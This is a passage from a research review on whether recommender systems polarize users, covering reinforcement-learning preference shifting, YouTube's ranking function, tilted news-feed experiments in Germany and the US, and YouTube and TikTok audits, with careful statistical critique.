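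Showing each user the closest available item doesn't prevent this, since even a close item gradually pulls the user toward it. Dean and Morgenstern solve this by choosing at random between items on different sides of the user. If one item is 20° to the left and another is 40° to the right, showing the nearer one 61% of the time and the other 39% makes the pulls cancel, so the user stays close to where they began.

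This works only if the system knows the user's initial preferences, has suitable items on each side of those preferences, and the user becomes less responsive over time. If responsiveness stays constant, the preferences keep jumping around. The guarantee also requires items that the user likes and that are less than 90 degrees apart, so the feed is not politically balanced. In this model, items from the opposing political side would push the user away.

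### Long-horizon training on real platforms

YouTube has used reinforcement learning since at least 2019. *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers* (Ditum, 2019) quotes the Google researcher Minmin Chen as saying that YouTube's new Reinforce algorithm could "lead the users towards a different state", rather than recommend familiar content. The aim was to broaden users' tastes so that they would watch for longer. "State" is also a technical term in reinforcement learning for the situation a system responds to, which here would include the user's history, so the quote may not be an admission of what Russell alleges. YouTube officials denied steering users to more extreme content, according to a *New York Times* report that Hmm Daily (2019) quotes.

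Algorithms of this type learn from records of what earlier recommenders showed, so they have trouble discovering long campaigns. If the old system showed a certain reader opposing items 10% of the time, nine in a row would occur about once in a billion sequences of nine. The learner also has to correct for how often the old system showed each item. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with ten items, of which the worst appear most often in the records. The learner settles on middling items unless it makes the correction, in which case it finds the best.

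A full correction would cover every later choice in the sequence, but it is very noisy. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, note that earlier work corrected only for the current item. A system corrected this way values each item as if the old recommender would choose everything after it. For the reader at −0.2, the old recommender would return to opposing items after one supporting item, so the system would estimate that the supporting item had lost clicks. Repeated retraining could overcome this in stages, starting with readers so close to neutral that a single item moves them to the other side.

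The clearest published account of a deployed system comes from YouTube. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a ranking system that YouTube launched on its Watch page and then on its Home and Shorts pages. For a single objective, it orders videos by

[chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of leaving)] × lift

The lift is the satisfaction expected after a click on the video minus the satisfaction expected if the user leaves the page. Suppose a video has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance that the user leaves, and a lift of 4. It scores ½ × 4 = 2. A second video with a 5% chance of a click, the same chance that the user leaves, and a lift of 9 scores ⅓ × 9 = 3, so it ranks first even though it will get half as many clicks.

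This system gives up immediate clicks for later reward, as Russell's argument requires. Since the lift includes everything that follows a click, it would also include any gain from a change in the user's tastes. But the system trains on the past few days of behaviour, so it can barely count gains that take months to arrive. It also rewards a measure of satisfaction with what people watch, rather than clicks. In live experiments lasting weeks, the first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and an improved model of how users click added 0.66%.

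YouTube's engineers also use live experiments to tune the weights on different rewards. This tuning is a slower version of the outer selection in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, and it could in principle favour settings that change users, even if nobody intends it to.

In other work, "long-term" often refers to a short period. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) measures expected satisfaction within one session, although its test on a large short-video platform ran for more than a month. According to Matveev and colleagues, the reinforcement learning in OneRec and OxygenREC, two deployed systems, mainly aligns recommendations with an existing ranking model and does not optimise long-term reward. Their own system plans across a session, with δ = 0.9. They tested it only on stored music data, where it increased the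 estimated total of likes and listening time.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The later platform studies described here do not measure it either, because they track satisfaction or estimated reward rather than opinions. YouTube's first experiment was close to a suitable test, since it compared the new ranking with the older hand-designed formula. To detect steering, researchers would also need to ask both groups about their views over several months, and check whether the long-horizon system had shown items that drew fewer clicks at first but moved people towards views that made them click more.

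## News recommenders tilted toward the reader in Germany and the United States

Simulations have to assume how people react to a feed, but an experiment can measure it. In *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) built a news recommender, deliberately tilted it toward the reader and tested it with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. In both countries, politically moderate people who used the tilted recommender held slightly more extreme opinions on immigration afterwards. The tilt had no clear effect on how people felt about the political parties.

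### Slant by star rating

The researchers collected thousands of news articles about migration from 45 American and 39 German outlets, ranging from major newspapers to partisan sites such as Breitbart. They removed outlet names, author names and pictures. Then 1,499 Americans and 1,635 Germans each gave star ratings to previews of four random articles. Participants also stated their interest in politics and their political position on a scale from 1 (left) to 11 (right). No one scored the articles themselves as left-wing or right-wing.

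Ludwig and colleagues sorted these raters into four groups: left (1 to 5), centre (6), right (7 to 11) and people with little interest in politics, whatever their position. An article counted as suitable for a reader if the reader's group had liked it. This measures slant only roughly, because the American raters produced just under 6,000 ratings for more than 10,000 articles, so most rated articles had only one rating. A left-wing rater might also give five stars to a well-written article that takes no side.

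In the main experiments, new participants answered the same questions and then used one of three feeds, chosen at random:

- The tilted feed offered only articles that the reader's own group had liked.
- The balanced feed took half of its articles from those the reader's group had liked and half from those the other groups had liked.
- The random feed ignored the ratings.

Each feed showed six headlines, each with the first 50 words of its article. Participants picked one article, read it and received six new suggestions, for five rounds in all. In later rounds, the tilted and balanced feeds also favoured articles whose wording resembled the participant's earlier choices. The table shows how many of the five articles people read had their own group's approval.

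| Readers | Random feed | Balanced feed | Tilted feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, left | 1.22 | 2.82 | 2.84 |
| Germany, centre | 1.59 | 3.49 | 3.68 |
| Germany, right | 1.01 | 1.34 | 2.49 |
| Germany, little interest | 1.59 | 3.55 | 3.47 |
| US, left | 1.22 | 4.38 | 4.46 |
| US, centre | 1.50 | 4.57 | 4.51 |
| US, right | 1.72 | 2.04 | 4.84 |
| US, little interest | 1.68 | 5.00 | 4.99 |

Compared with the random feed, the tilted feed at least doubled the number of approved articles read in every group. But except among right-wing readers, people on the balanced feed read about as many approved articles as people on the tilted feed. Ludwig and colleagues attribute this to the readers' own choices, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. The balanced lists were probably less balanced than the researchers intended, because every American with little interest in politics who used the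 balanced feed read five approved articles out of five. Someone choosing at random from lists that were half approved would do so one time in 32.

### Small effects near the centre

After the last article, participants rated 12 statements about refugees and immigration on a seven-point scale. The researchers calculated how far the answers were from the neutral midpoint and called this ideological polarization. It measures how extreme opinions are, regardless of direction, so someone who switches from mildly welcoming to strongly hostile counts as more polarized.

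The researchers measured affective polarization with feeling thermometers. In the United States, they calculated the gap between a person's ratings of Democrats and Republicans. In Germany, they calculated the average gap between a person's rating of their favourite party and their ratings of each of the other five in parliament.

They then fitted an equation in which the effect of a feed depends on e, a person's distance from the centre of the left–right scale. It runs from 1 for people exactly at the centre to 6 for those at either end. Compared with the random feed, the tilted feed changed ideological polarization by

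0.17 − 0.04e in Germany and 0.17 − 0.03e in the United States

The 0.17 effect is statistically significant in both countries, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08, but it is the effect at e = 0, a score nobody can have. The next table gives the effects at the two ends of the actual range. The brackets contain approximate 95% intervals, based on the published coefficients, the sample sizes and the spread of scores.

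| Change compared with the random feed | At the centre (e = 1) | At the far ends (e = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological, tilted feed, Germany | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.23) | −0.07 (−0.25 to 0.11) |
| Ideological, tilted feed, US | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.27) | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) |
| Ideological, balanced feed, Germany | 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.14) | −0.16 (−0.34 to 0.02) |
| Ideological, balanced feed, US | 0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) | 0.05 (−0.13 to 0.23) |
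| Affective, tilted feed, Germany | −3.1 (−6 to 0) | 0.3 (−6 to 6) |
| Affective, tilted feed, US | 4.4 (−2 to 11) | −0.8 (−10 to 8) |
| Affective, balanced feed, Germany | −5.5 (−9 to −2) | 2.3 (−4 to 8) |
| Affective, balanced feed, US | −2.8 (−10 to 4) | 3.9 (−5 to 13) |

For people at the centre, the tilted feed raised opinion extremity by about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is roughly equivalent to moving one or two of the 12 answers one step further from neutral.

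There is stronger evidence that the feed affected moderates than that it affected only moderates. The intervals at the far ends are wide, and the American one includes the 0.14 found at the centre. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that the effect does not change significantly with e in either country. They identified the pattern from plots of the fitted lines, having asked whether political extremity mattered without predicting how. Müller's publication list marks several of his studies as preregistered, but not this one. The pattern runs in the same direction in both countries, so the difference between moderates and others deserves a proper test, but it could still be chance.

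The lack of an affective result in the United States is not strong evidence that there was no effect, either. The interval for American centrists runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11, and a rise of 11 would be a substantial effect from five articles.

In Germany, the balanced feed lowered affective polarization among centrists by 5.5 points, the result with the strongest statistical support in the study. Balance may not have been the reason, because the tilted feed also lowered it by 3.1 points, and the difference between the two is well within the margin of error. Both feeds left out articles that raters had disliked, whereas the random feed included them. The random articles may have made people feel cooler towards other parties, rather than the balanced ones making them feel warmer.

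Ludwig and colleagues also report that the balanced feed raised affective polarization among Germans with extreme views. Its effect differed significantly between moderate and extreme participants. But the estimated rise among participants with the most extreme views is only 2.3 points and could easily be zero, so the study is poor evidence that opposing views repel people.

### Why moderates might have moved

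One possible reason is that moderates had more room to rise on the index of ideological polarization, though the average person at the far ends had room too. On the random feed, the fitted equation puts Germans at the far ends at about 2.4 and those at the centre at 1.6. For Americans, the figures are 2.1 and 1.7. The index goes up to at least 3, so the average person at the far ends had room for an increase several times larger than the one among moderates. Some individuals may already have been at the maximum, but the published averages do not show how many.

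Moderates might also have started with weaker views on immigration. This can't be tested with the data, because the researchers did not ask people for their views on immigration before they read the articles, or how certain they were of those views. Someone in the middle of the left–right scale can still have firm opinions on asylum.

Ludwig and colleagues suggest that the tilted feed was a bigger change for moderates, who usually read a more balanced mix of news. This fits simulations by Liu, Shivaram and Culotta, in which recommenders gave less diverse content to users with more extreme preferences. Ludwig's team did not record what participants normally read, but the reading table allows a partial check. In Germany, the tilted feed added 2.1 approved articles for centrists and about 1.5 for people on the left and right. In the United States, it added 3.0 for centrists and slightly more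 for the other groups, so a larger increase in approved articles during the experiment can't explain the American result, though a larger change from people's usual reading might.

A more basic difficulty is that the feed for people exactly at the centre was not designed to lean left or right. They received articles that other centrists, or other people with little interest in politics, had liked. Perhaps centrists share a lean on immigration and received articles that supported it, or perhaps articles that people rate highly are more persuasive, whichever side they take.

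### Matching words instead of politics

In the group's earlier experiment, *Divided by the Algorithm?* (Ludwig, Grote and colleagues, 2023), 750 people in Germany chose and read four articles about migration. The recommender used no information about politics. It compared the words in each article with those in the articles a person had already chosen, giving more weight to rare words. An article demanding more deportation flights to Afghanistan and one condemning them share most of their distinctive words, so this method would treat them as similar. It narrows the subject of the feed without necessarily making the feed more agreeable.

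The researchers tested this plain version and two others, one that favoured articles with a negative tone and one that favoured articles with a neutral tone. Compared with showing random articles, none of the three had a significant average effect on ideological or affective polarization, or on how polarized people thought society was.

The two studies' estimates are close, although their results seem to contradict each other. Converted to the same units, the plain recommender's estimated effect on ideological polarization is about 0.08 in the earlier study, and the 2025 equation gives 0.07 for the average German participant. The earlier study had about 190 people in each group, too few to distinguish an effect of that size from zero, and it did not examine moderates separately.

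It did find two significant results among 12 comparisons involving reading time. Among people who read for longer, the negative version was associated with more affective polarization and the neutral version with less ideological polarization. Participants chose how long to read, so those who read for longer may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Separating the side from the selection

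A different German team separately varied which side the arguments took and how they were chosen. Kelm, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *How algorithmically curated online environments influence users’ political polarization*, surveyed the same people three times in 2020 and analysed 843 of them. The study covered genetically modified crops and a ban on plastic packaging, and asked for people's opinions on each topic roughly two months before showing them any arguments about it. Each participant then saw six arguments, either all for or all against their own side. In half of the cases an algorithm picked arguments that similar people had found convincing, and in the other half the arguments were picked at random.

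On plastic packaging, people who saw like-minded arguments scored 1.68 on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 is the strongest support for their original side. Those who saw opposing arguments scored 1.35. On modified crops, the scores were 1.13 and 0.94, a difference that could be due to chance. On both topics, those who saw like-minded arguments felt more hostile towards people on the other side, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. No group saw a mix of arguments, so these differences may come from opposing arguments moderating people rather than agreeable ones making them more extreme.

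The algorithm did not strengthen the effect of like-minded arguments. On modified crops, however, people who saw arguments it selected held their original side more firmly than people who saw randomly chosen ones (1.15 against 0.90), whether or not the arguments agreed with them. This somewhat supports the idea that persuasive material can harden opinions regardless of which side it takes, which may partly explain what happened to the centrists in 2025.

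Later experiments have used designs similar to the 2025 one but have not repeated it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, detected no short-term effect of more partisan video recommendations. Sergaš, Tkalčič and Ferwerda (2026), in *Evaluating Depolarization-Oriented News Ranking Strategies Using LLM-Generated Articles*, gave 90 people the same five articles on gun laws in seven different orders and found no effect. Everyone read all five articles, so the experiment tested only their order, and one of its groups contained a single person.

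*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes a larger experiment, with about 1,500 participants, that did find that simple changes in how a system samples and ranks posts affect people's beliefs. The results suggest that other ways of choosing posts could bring people closer to agreement and make their beliefs more accurate.

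### From five articles to a daily feed

Participants in the 2025 study had to pick an article in every round, so they could not skip the news. They read about one topic, without the outlet names that might have made them trust or dismiss an article. The German experiment took place around March 2022, when many Ukrainian refugees were arriving, but its articles dated from 2019 and 2020. None of this biases the comparison between feeds, but the effects could differ for other topics and in calmer times.

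The tilted feed also differs from a commercial one in whose tastes it follows, since it gave moderates what other moderates had liked. In the model from *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), the more a ranking rewards engagement and personalization, the more it shows less extreme users the content that extreme users consume. If real feeds work this way, moderates could face a stronger push than they did in the experiment.

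Ludwig and colleagues expect that daily use could have larger effects than five articles did, but this depends on how long the effect lasts, which they did not measure. If each day's reading added 0.13 to a moderate's opinion extremity, and a fixed share, s, of the accumulated effect survived until the next day, the total would level off at 0.13/(1 − s). That is 0.26 if half survives and 1.3 if 90% survives, and an increase of 1.3 would take the average German centrist from 1.6 to 2.9. A second survey a few days later, with no reading in between, would have helped to tell these cases apart.

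## YouTube audits and the slanted-recommendation experiments

Ludwig and colleagues built a tilted feed to test its effect on readers. Researchers have separately studied whether real platforms tilt their feeds this way, most often on YouTube. In a 2018 *New York Times* column, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube's recommendations became more and more extreme. She wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, Hillary Clinton videos led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and even videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons.

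The "rabbit hole" claim is stronger than the filter-bubble claim because, as Liu and colleagues explain, it also requires the items to become more extreme as the viewer keeps watching. A feed could be one-sided for years without becoming any more extreme.

### Ways to audit a recommender

Outsiders can't inspect YouTube's system, so they study what it recommends. Many use automated accounts, known as sock puppets, to watch videos and record the suggestions shown beside them.

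| Method | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts with no history | What YouTube offers a newcomer | What it offers people whose habits it knows |
| Automated accounts trained on one kind of video | How recommendations respond to a viewing history | Whether real people have such histories, or click on what they get |
| Real users' accounts, following a fixed clicking rule | What YouTube offers people with real histories | What those people would have clicked on |
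| Browsing panels | What people watch and how they got there | What YouTube offered them and they ignored |
| Counterfactual bots, which copy a real user and then follow the recommendations | How the user's own choices differ from the recommender's | What the user would have watched with no recommender at all |

None of these methods measures whether the videos change anyone's beliefs.

### What the YouTube studies found

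Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published an influential early audit in 2020. According to Liu and colleagues, it covered 349 channels, more than 330,000 videos and nearly 6 million people who commented on them. People who commented on channels from the "alt-lite" or the "intellectual dark web", two loose groups of provocative commentators, were more likely to comment later on channels from the white nationalist "alt-right". Recommendations also led from the first two groups to the alt-right, but none led there directly from mainstream media. The comments can't show whether people moved to alt-right channels because of recommendations or their own interests.

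In 2022, Megan Brown and colleagues asked people to log in to their own YouTube accounts, start from an assigned video and click the recommendation in a fixed position more than 20 times. Liu and colleagues report that Brown's team found only a modest correlation between people's politics and the slant of their recommendations, and that the recommendations leaned slightly to the right for everybody.

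Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 automated accounts. Each watched 100 videos from one of five categories, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds apiece. To score a video's slant, the researchers looked at the people who had tweeted it and counted how many well-known right-wing accounts (R) and left-wing accounts (L) those people followed:

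slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and anything from 0.6 up counts as very right. The first homepage recommendation was very right 65.5% of the time for accounts trained on very-right videos, and very left 58.0% of the time for those trained on very-left videos.

Haroon and colleagues then had the accounts follow YouTube's "up next" suggestion for 20 steps. By the end, very-right accounts were getting 37% more very-right videos than at the start, while the share of very-left videos stayed about the same for very-left accounts. The agreeable videos barely became more extreme, with their average slant going from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left.

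That is a very small shift, but the score measures how one-sided a video's audience is, not how radical its content is. A routine speech that only Republicans share could score higher than a conspiracy video that people on both sides share. Haroon and colleagues therefore also counted recommended videos from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. The share of such recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then fell somewhat. About 36% of the accounts came across at least one, close to the 33% that a 2% chance at each of 20 steps would produce. The list is also broad, with categories for socialists and religious conservatives as well as for followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory.

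Studies that tracked people's browsing were more reassuring. A 2021 study led by Homa Hosseinmardi followed what a large, representative sample of Americans viewed across the web. People often reached political videos through links on other sites, and those who watched radical videos also tended to read similar material elsewhere. On average, their consumption of radical videos did not rise over the months or within a session. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) combined a national survey with browser plug-ins and found that few people watched extremist channels. Those who did tended to hold hostile views about women, and many already subscribed to the channels. Liu and colleagues note that recommendations may still have first introduced some of these viewers to the channels.

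### Copying a viewer, then letting go

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined panel data on what people chose to watch with an audit of what YouTube recommended. They selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many from people who watched far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos from the history, while the other three followed recommendations. Of those three, one took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one a random suggestion from the sidebar and one a random suggestion from the homepage.

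For people who watched mostly centrist videos, the four bots' paths were similar. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real person had. Each far-right video among a person's first 60 widened this gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on a slant scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so thirty such videos would widen it by about one standard deviation. Ribeiro, also an author of this study, wrote on X that someone who followed the algorithm at random "probably would consume less radical content" than usual, as the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024) reports in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*.

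A second experiment tested how long a far-right history affects recommendations after a viewer's habits change. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist person's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked like a centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. Lengthening the far-right history to 120 videos slowed the homepage's adjustment further, but not the sidebar's.

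The far-right results come from few people, since only about 1% of the histories in the panel fell into that group. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. YouTube had changed its system in 2019, and the company says this cut the time people spent on "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. Tufekci wrote before that change, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that nobody can now recreate the older YouTube to check the column's claims.

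### Moderating compared with what?

Haroon's team found that YouTube favours agreeable videos, and Hosseinmardi's found that it moderates what partisans watch. Both can be true because the teams used different baselines. In Haroon's study, 65.5% of first recommendations to very-right accounts were very right, compared with 24.1% for accounts trained on centrist videos. Relative to the centrist accounts, YouTube over-supplied agreeable videos by 41 percentage points. But the very-right accounts were trained only on very-right videos, so their recommendations were also 34.5 points less one-sided than the videos they had watched.

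The choice of baseline also affects which side seems to get the more personalised feed. If both categories on an account's own side count as agreeable, the first recommendation was agreeable 81.7% of the time for very-right accounts and 77% of the time for very-left ones. Centrist accounts, the baseline here, got right-leaning videos 44.4% of the time and left-leaning ones 25.5% of the time. Training therefore added about 37 percentage points on the right and 51 on the left. The right-wing accounts had more agreeable feeds because the baseline recommendations leaned right, even though YouTube responded less strongly to their history.

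Even that lean is uncertain. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 bots in six political groups, reached the opposite conclusion.

The counterfactual bots also leave out an important baseline, which is YouTube with no recommender. Suppose 40 of every 100 recommended videos are far right, and a viewer opens 70% of those and 20% of the rest. The viewer watches 28 far-right videos and 12 others, so 70% of their viewing is far right. For a bot that clicks at random, the figure is 40%, which makes the recommender look strongly moderating. But suppose the same person had only a search page on which 20 of every 100 videos were far right. With the same habits, they would watch 14 far-right videos and 16 others, so 47% of their viewing would be far right. The recommender would have raised that share from 47% to 70%, even though it offered a milder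 mix than the viewer chose. These numbers are invented, but no result from the counterfactual bots rules out a similar case.

The studies agree more closely on the rabbit hole itself. Neither Haroon's trails nor Hosseinmardi's bots showed more than a slight rise in extremity from one video to the next. Liu and colleagues scored the transcripts of recommended videos and found that extreme videos led, on average, to slightly milder ones. The evidence since 2019 fits a feed that reflects people's leanings without steadily intensifying them, alongside a small and persistent supply of fringe channels.

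### Newer audits, mostly of TikTok

A French audit suggests that a feed can favour the political extremes even when the viewer has no watch history. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 12,000 sessions in YouTube's news section during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Each session started with a blank history and a random news video, followed by four more on autoplay. Far-left and far-right figures dominated among the politicians whose videos YouTube recommended from the first step, and their share grew only slightly as the sessions went on. In total, the team counted 444,116 recommendations for the far left, 150,927 for the far right and fewer than 1,500 for the centre, moderate left and moderate right combined.

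The exact counts are doubtful because they add up to roughly twice the number of recommendations that the paper attributes to all YouTube-native creators, the category that includes the politicians. This discrepancy is too small to explain the shortage of moderates, but the recommender may not have caused that shortage. Only a handful of moderate politicians' channels were among the 1,000 most recommended sources, and Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the recommendations with what politicians had uploaded. If the far left made more videos that people watched, a neutral popularity ranking would produce much the same result.

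TikTok's "For You" feed gives users less choice over what they watch. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) created new accounts every week for 27 weeks before the election. The partisan accounts watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Accounts on both sides got mostly agreeable political videos. Republican accounts got about 11.5% more of them than Democratic accounts, while Democratic accounts saw more videos from the other side, mainly attacks on Democrats.

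The researchers also report that partisan accounts received more agreeable content over time. Each account lasted only a week, so the trend compares new accounts in October with new accounts in May and isn't evidence of a rabbit hole. It shows that TikTok's feed became more partisan as the election approached, perhaps because users and creators did. Within each week, the amount of political content jumped after training and then declined.

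Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, followed accounts for longer, up to 15 days at about an hour a day. Their bots used a language model to recognise videos on their assigned side of a topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked them. They also responded to cooking videos. Accounts trained on US politics kept getting political videos, mostly from their own side, and the mix did not become more one-sided. For accounts trained on other polarising topics, those topics nearly vanished and cooking videos took their place. In total, the politics accounts saw 5,117 political videos, while the climate change accounts saw only six about the climate.

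Another group of accounts watched both political sides equally. The left-leaning share of the political videos in their feeds rose from about 85% to about 90%. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States in January 2026 may explain this. Together with the Republican skew of 2024, this left lean suggests that a feed's politics depend heavily on when they are measured. Pecher and colleagues also cite a study of YouTube Shorts, the platform's short-video feed, in which recommendations that began with the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's election moved rapidly toward entertainment.

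The results of these audits depend on details of how the bots behave. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos did not get a noticeably partisan feed. An audit whose bots only watch might therefore miss personalisation that liking and bookmarking would trigger.

Large datasets can also mislead when they contain repeated measurements of the same items. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) tested whether TikTok hides one side of contested issues, using 556,946 hourly observations with a median of 99 per video. Treating 99 readings of one video as 99 separate videos can make the margin of error about ten times too small. The study found suppression using the conventional analysis, but no evidence of a moderate or large effect when it compared accounts instead.

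### A copy of YouTube with the mix under control

Liu and colleagues tested what audits can't, namely whether a more slanted set of recommendations changes people's minds. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos and took the recommendations from YouTube's own data. They then adjusted the mix. In all, 8,883 Americans took part in four experiments:

| Study | Issue | Began | Participants | Recruited through |
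|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gun control | June 2021 | 2,583 | Mechanical Turk |
| 2 | Minimum wage | April 2022 | 2,442 | Mechanical Turk |
| 3 | Minimum wage | April 2022 | 2,826 | YouGov |
| 4 | Minimum wage | May 2024 | 1,032 | Mechanical Turk |

Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and YouGov is a polling company. The researchers deliberately chose one issue that sharply divides Americans by party, guns, and one that divides them less, the minimum wage. They expected opinions on the minimum wage to be easier to change.

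In the first three studies, participants answered questions about the issue and came back about a week later to watch videos. The researchers used the earlier answers to divide them into liberal, moderate and conservative thirds. Liberals started with a liberal video, conservatives with a conservative one, and moderates with one or the other at random. After each video, the site offered four more. On the balanced version, two took the same side as the video just watched and two took the other side. On the slanted version, three took the same side and one took the other. Participants chose up to four further videos and could skip ahead after 30 seconds of each. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and participants took a second survey immediately afterwards.

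The experiment used the recommendations YouTube gives a viewer with no history, so it did not test personalisation. It presented them in a mix more slanted than YouTube's own, because the researchers reasoned that if this mix had little effect, YouTube's would have less.

To choose videos against their side, people also had to be able to tell which side a video was on. In a separate test, participants guessed a video's leaning from its thumbnail and title better than chance, but they found liberal videos about gun control particularly hard to identify.

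### What people watched

Averaged across the three studies, the slanted version led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. Moderates also chose more videos from the side they had started on.

People favoured agreeable videos only slightly when choosing what to watch. In every group of liberals and conservatives, the share of agreeable videos was 4 to 5 percentage points higher than random clicking would have produced.

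The slanted version changed viewing time in two cases. In Study 3, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer. In Study 1, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of these "moderates" leaned somewhat liberal, because the sample did, and disliked being offered another three conservative videos.

### What people thought afterwards

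The researchers combined answers on the issue into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Depending on the study, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 to 0.04 between the slanted and balanced versions, after correcting for the number of tests. This implies 95% confidence intervals reaching very roughly 0.01 to 0.03 either side of an estimate.

Ten of the twelve comparisons of policy attitudes in the first three studies showed no significant difference. The two exceptions were both in Study 3, where conservatives on the slanted version ended up 0.03 more conservative than those on the balanced one, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. Study 2 covered the same issue and found neither effect, though its final sample was much smaller (1,679, compared with 2,715 in Study 3).

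For conservatives in Study 1, the upper end of the 95% interval was no higher than 0.04. Liu and colleagues equate 0.04 with 16% of people moving up one level on every five-point question. The slanted version had no significant effect on affective polarization, which the team measured by asking how warmly people felt toward each party, how smart they thought its supporters were and how comfortable they would be having them as friends.

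Study 4 tested the rabbit-hole idea directly by showing participants a fixed series of videos on one side of the minimum-wage debate. For some participants, the videos became steadily more extreme. Their opinions ended up no different from those of participants whose videos stayed at the same level. The side they watched affected moderates, but the escalation did not.

### A difference of half a video

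The null results are less surprising when we work out how far apart the two versions were. The slanted list always followed the last video, so one choice from the other side tipped the next list in that direction. Someone who clicked at random on the slanted version would choose a video from the starting side with probability

½ + ½ × (½)ᵏ

at the kth choice, which gives 75%, 62.5%, 56% and 53%. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% on the balanced version. Over four choices, that 12-point difference amounts to about half a video. Liberals' actual choices differed by only a quarter of a video.

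Liu and colleagues defend the length of their sessions by noting that comparable persuasion experiments in the journal *PNAS* exposed people to their material for a median of 101 seconds. But the 23 minutes cover the whole session, most of which was much the same in both groups. Videos averaged 4.6 minutes, so half a video is a little over two minutes.

They also point out that the design did detect an effect of the first video. On the slanted version, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The estimated effects of the first video were two to three times the smallest effect of the slanted feed that the design could reliably detect. But these groups also differed more in what they watched. Under random clicking, they would have differed by about 1.9 videos, counting the first video and almost one later choice, which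 is four times the difference between the slanted and balanced versions.

If opinions move in proportion to the number of videos, the slanted feed should have had a quarter of the first video's effect. That is between half and three-quarters of the smallest effect the studies could reliably detect, so they would often have missed it. In the balanced version, where only the first video differed, the first video's effect on moderates was too small to distinguish from zero, which fits the same pattern. The calculation is rough because people did not click at random, and the first video, which nobody chose, may have had more influence than a later one.

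These experiments give strong evidence that adding one more agreeable video to each list of four does not quickly radicalise the average viewer, but weaker evidence that the videos themselves do not persuade. Ludwig and colleagues' tilted feed changed a larger share of the items, two or three articles out of five, which may help explain why they found a small effect among moderates after only those five articles.

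### Months, minorities and unfamiliar issues

A shift too small to detect in one session could still matter if it accumulated. As with the five articles in Ludwig's experiment, the total would depend on how much of each shift lasted, which one session can't show. If each session added 0.01 and nine-tenths of the total lasted until the next, the shift would eventually reach 0.10, equivalent to 40% of people moving one level on every five-point question. The team ran a third survey in Studies 1 and 2, about a week after the videos. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), an earlier version of the paper covering the first three studies, explains that they did not analyse this survey because they had found no substantial effects immediately after viewing.

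Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment on YouTube itself, with more than 2,000 frequent users. Nudges led people to watch more balanced news over time but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. This counts against the idea that small changes in a feed build up quickly, although more balanced news is not quite the opposite of a more slanted feed.

Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If the slanted version moved 2% of participants by half the length of the scale and had no effect on anyone else, the average would change by 0.01. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, political interest or YouTube use, but the people most at risk may not stand out in these ways. Chen's study suggests looking for strong resentments instead. If 1% of the participants in Study 3 had resembled the far-right viewers in Hosseinmardi's panel, about 27 such people would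 have been split between the two versions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also doubt that such people often volunteer for experiments.

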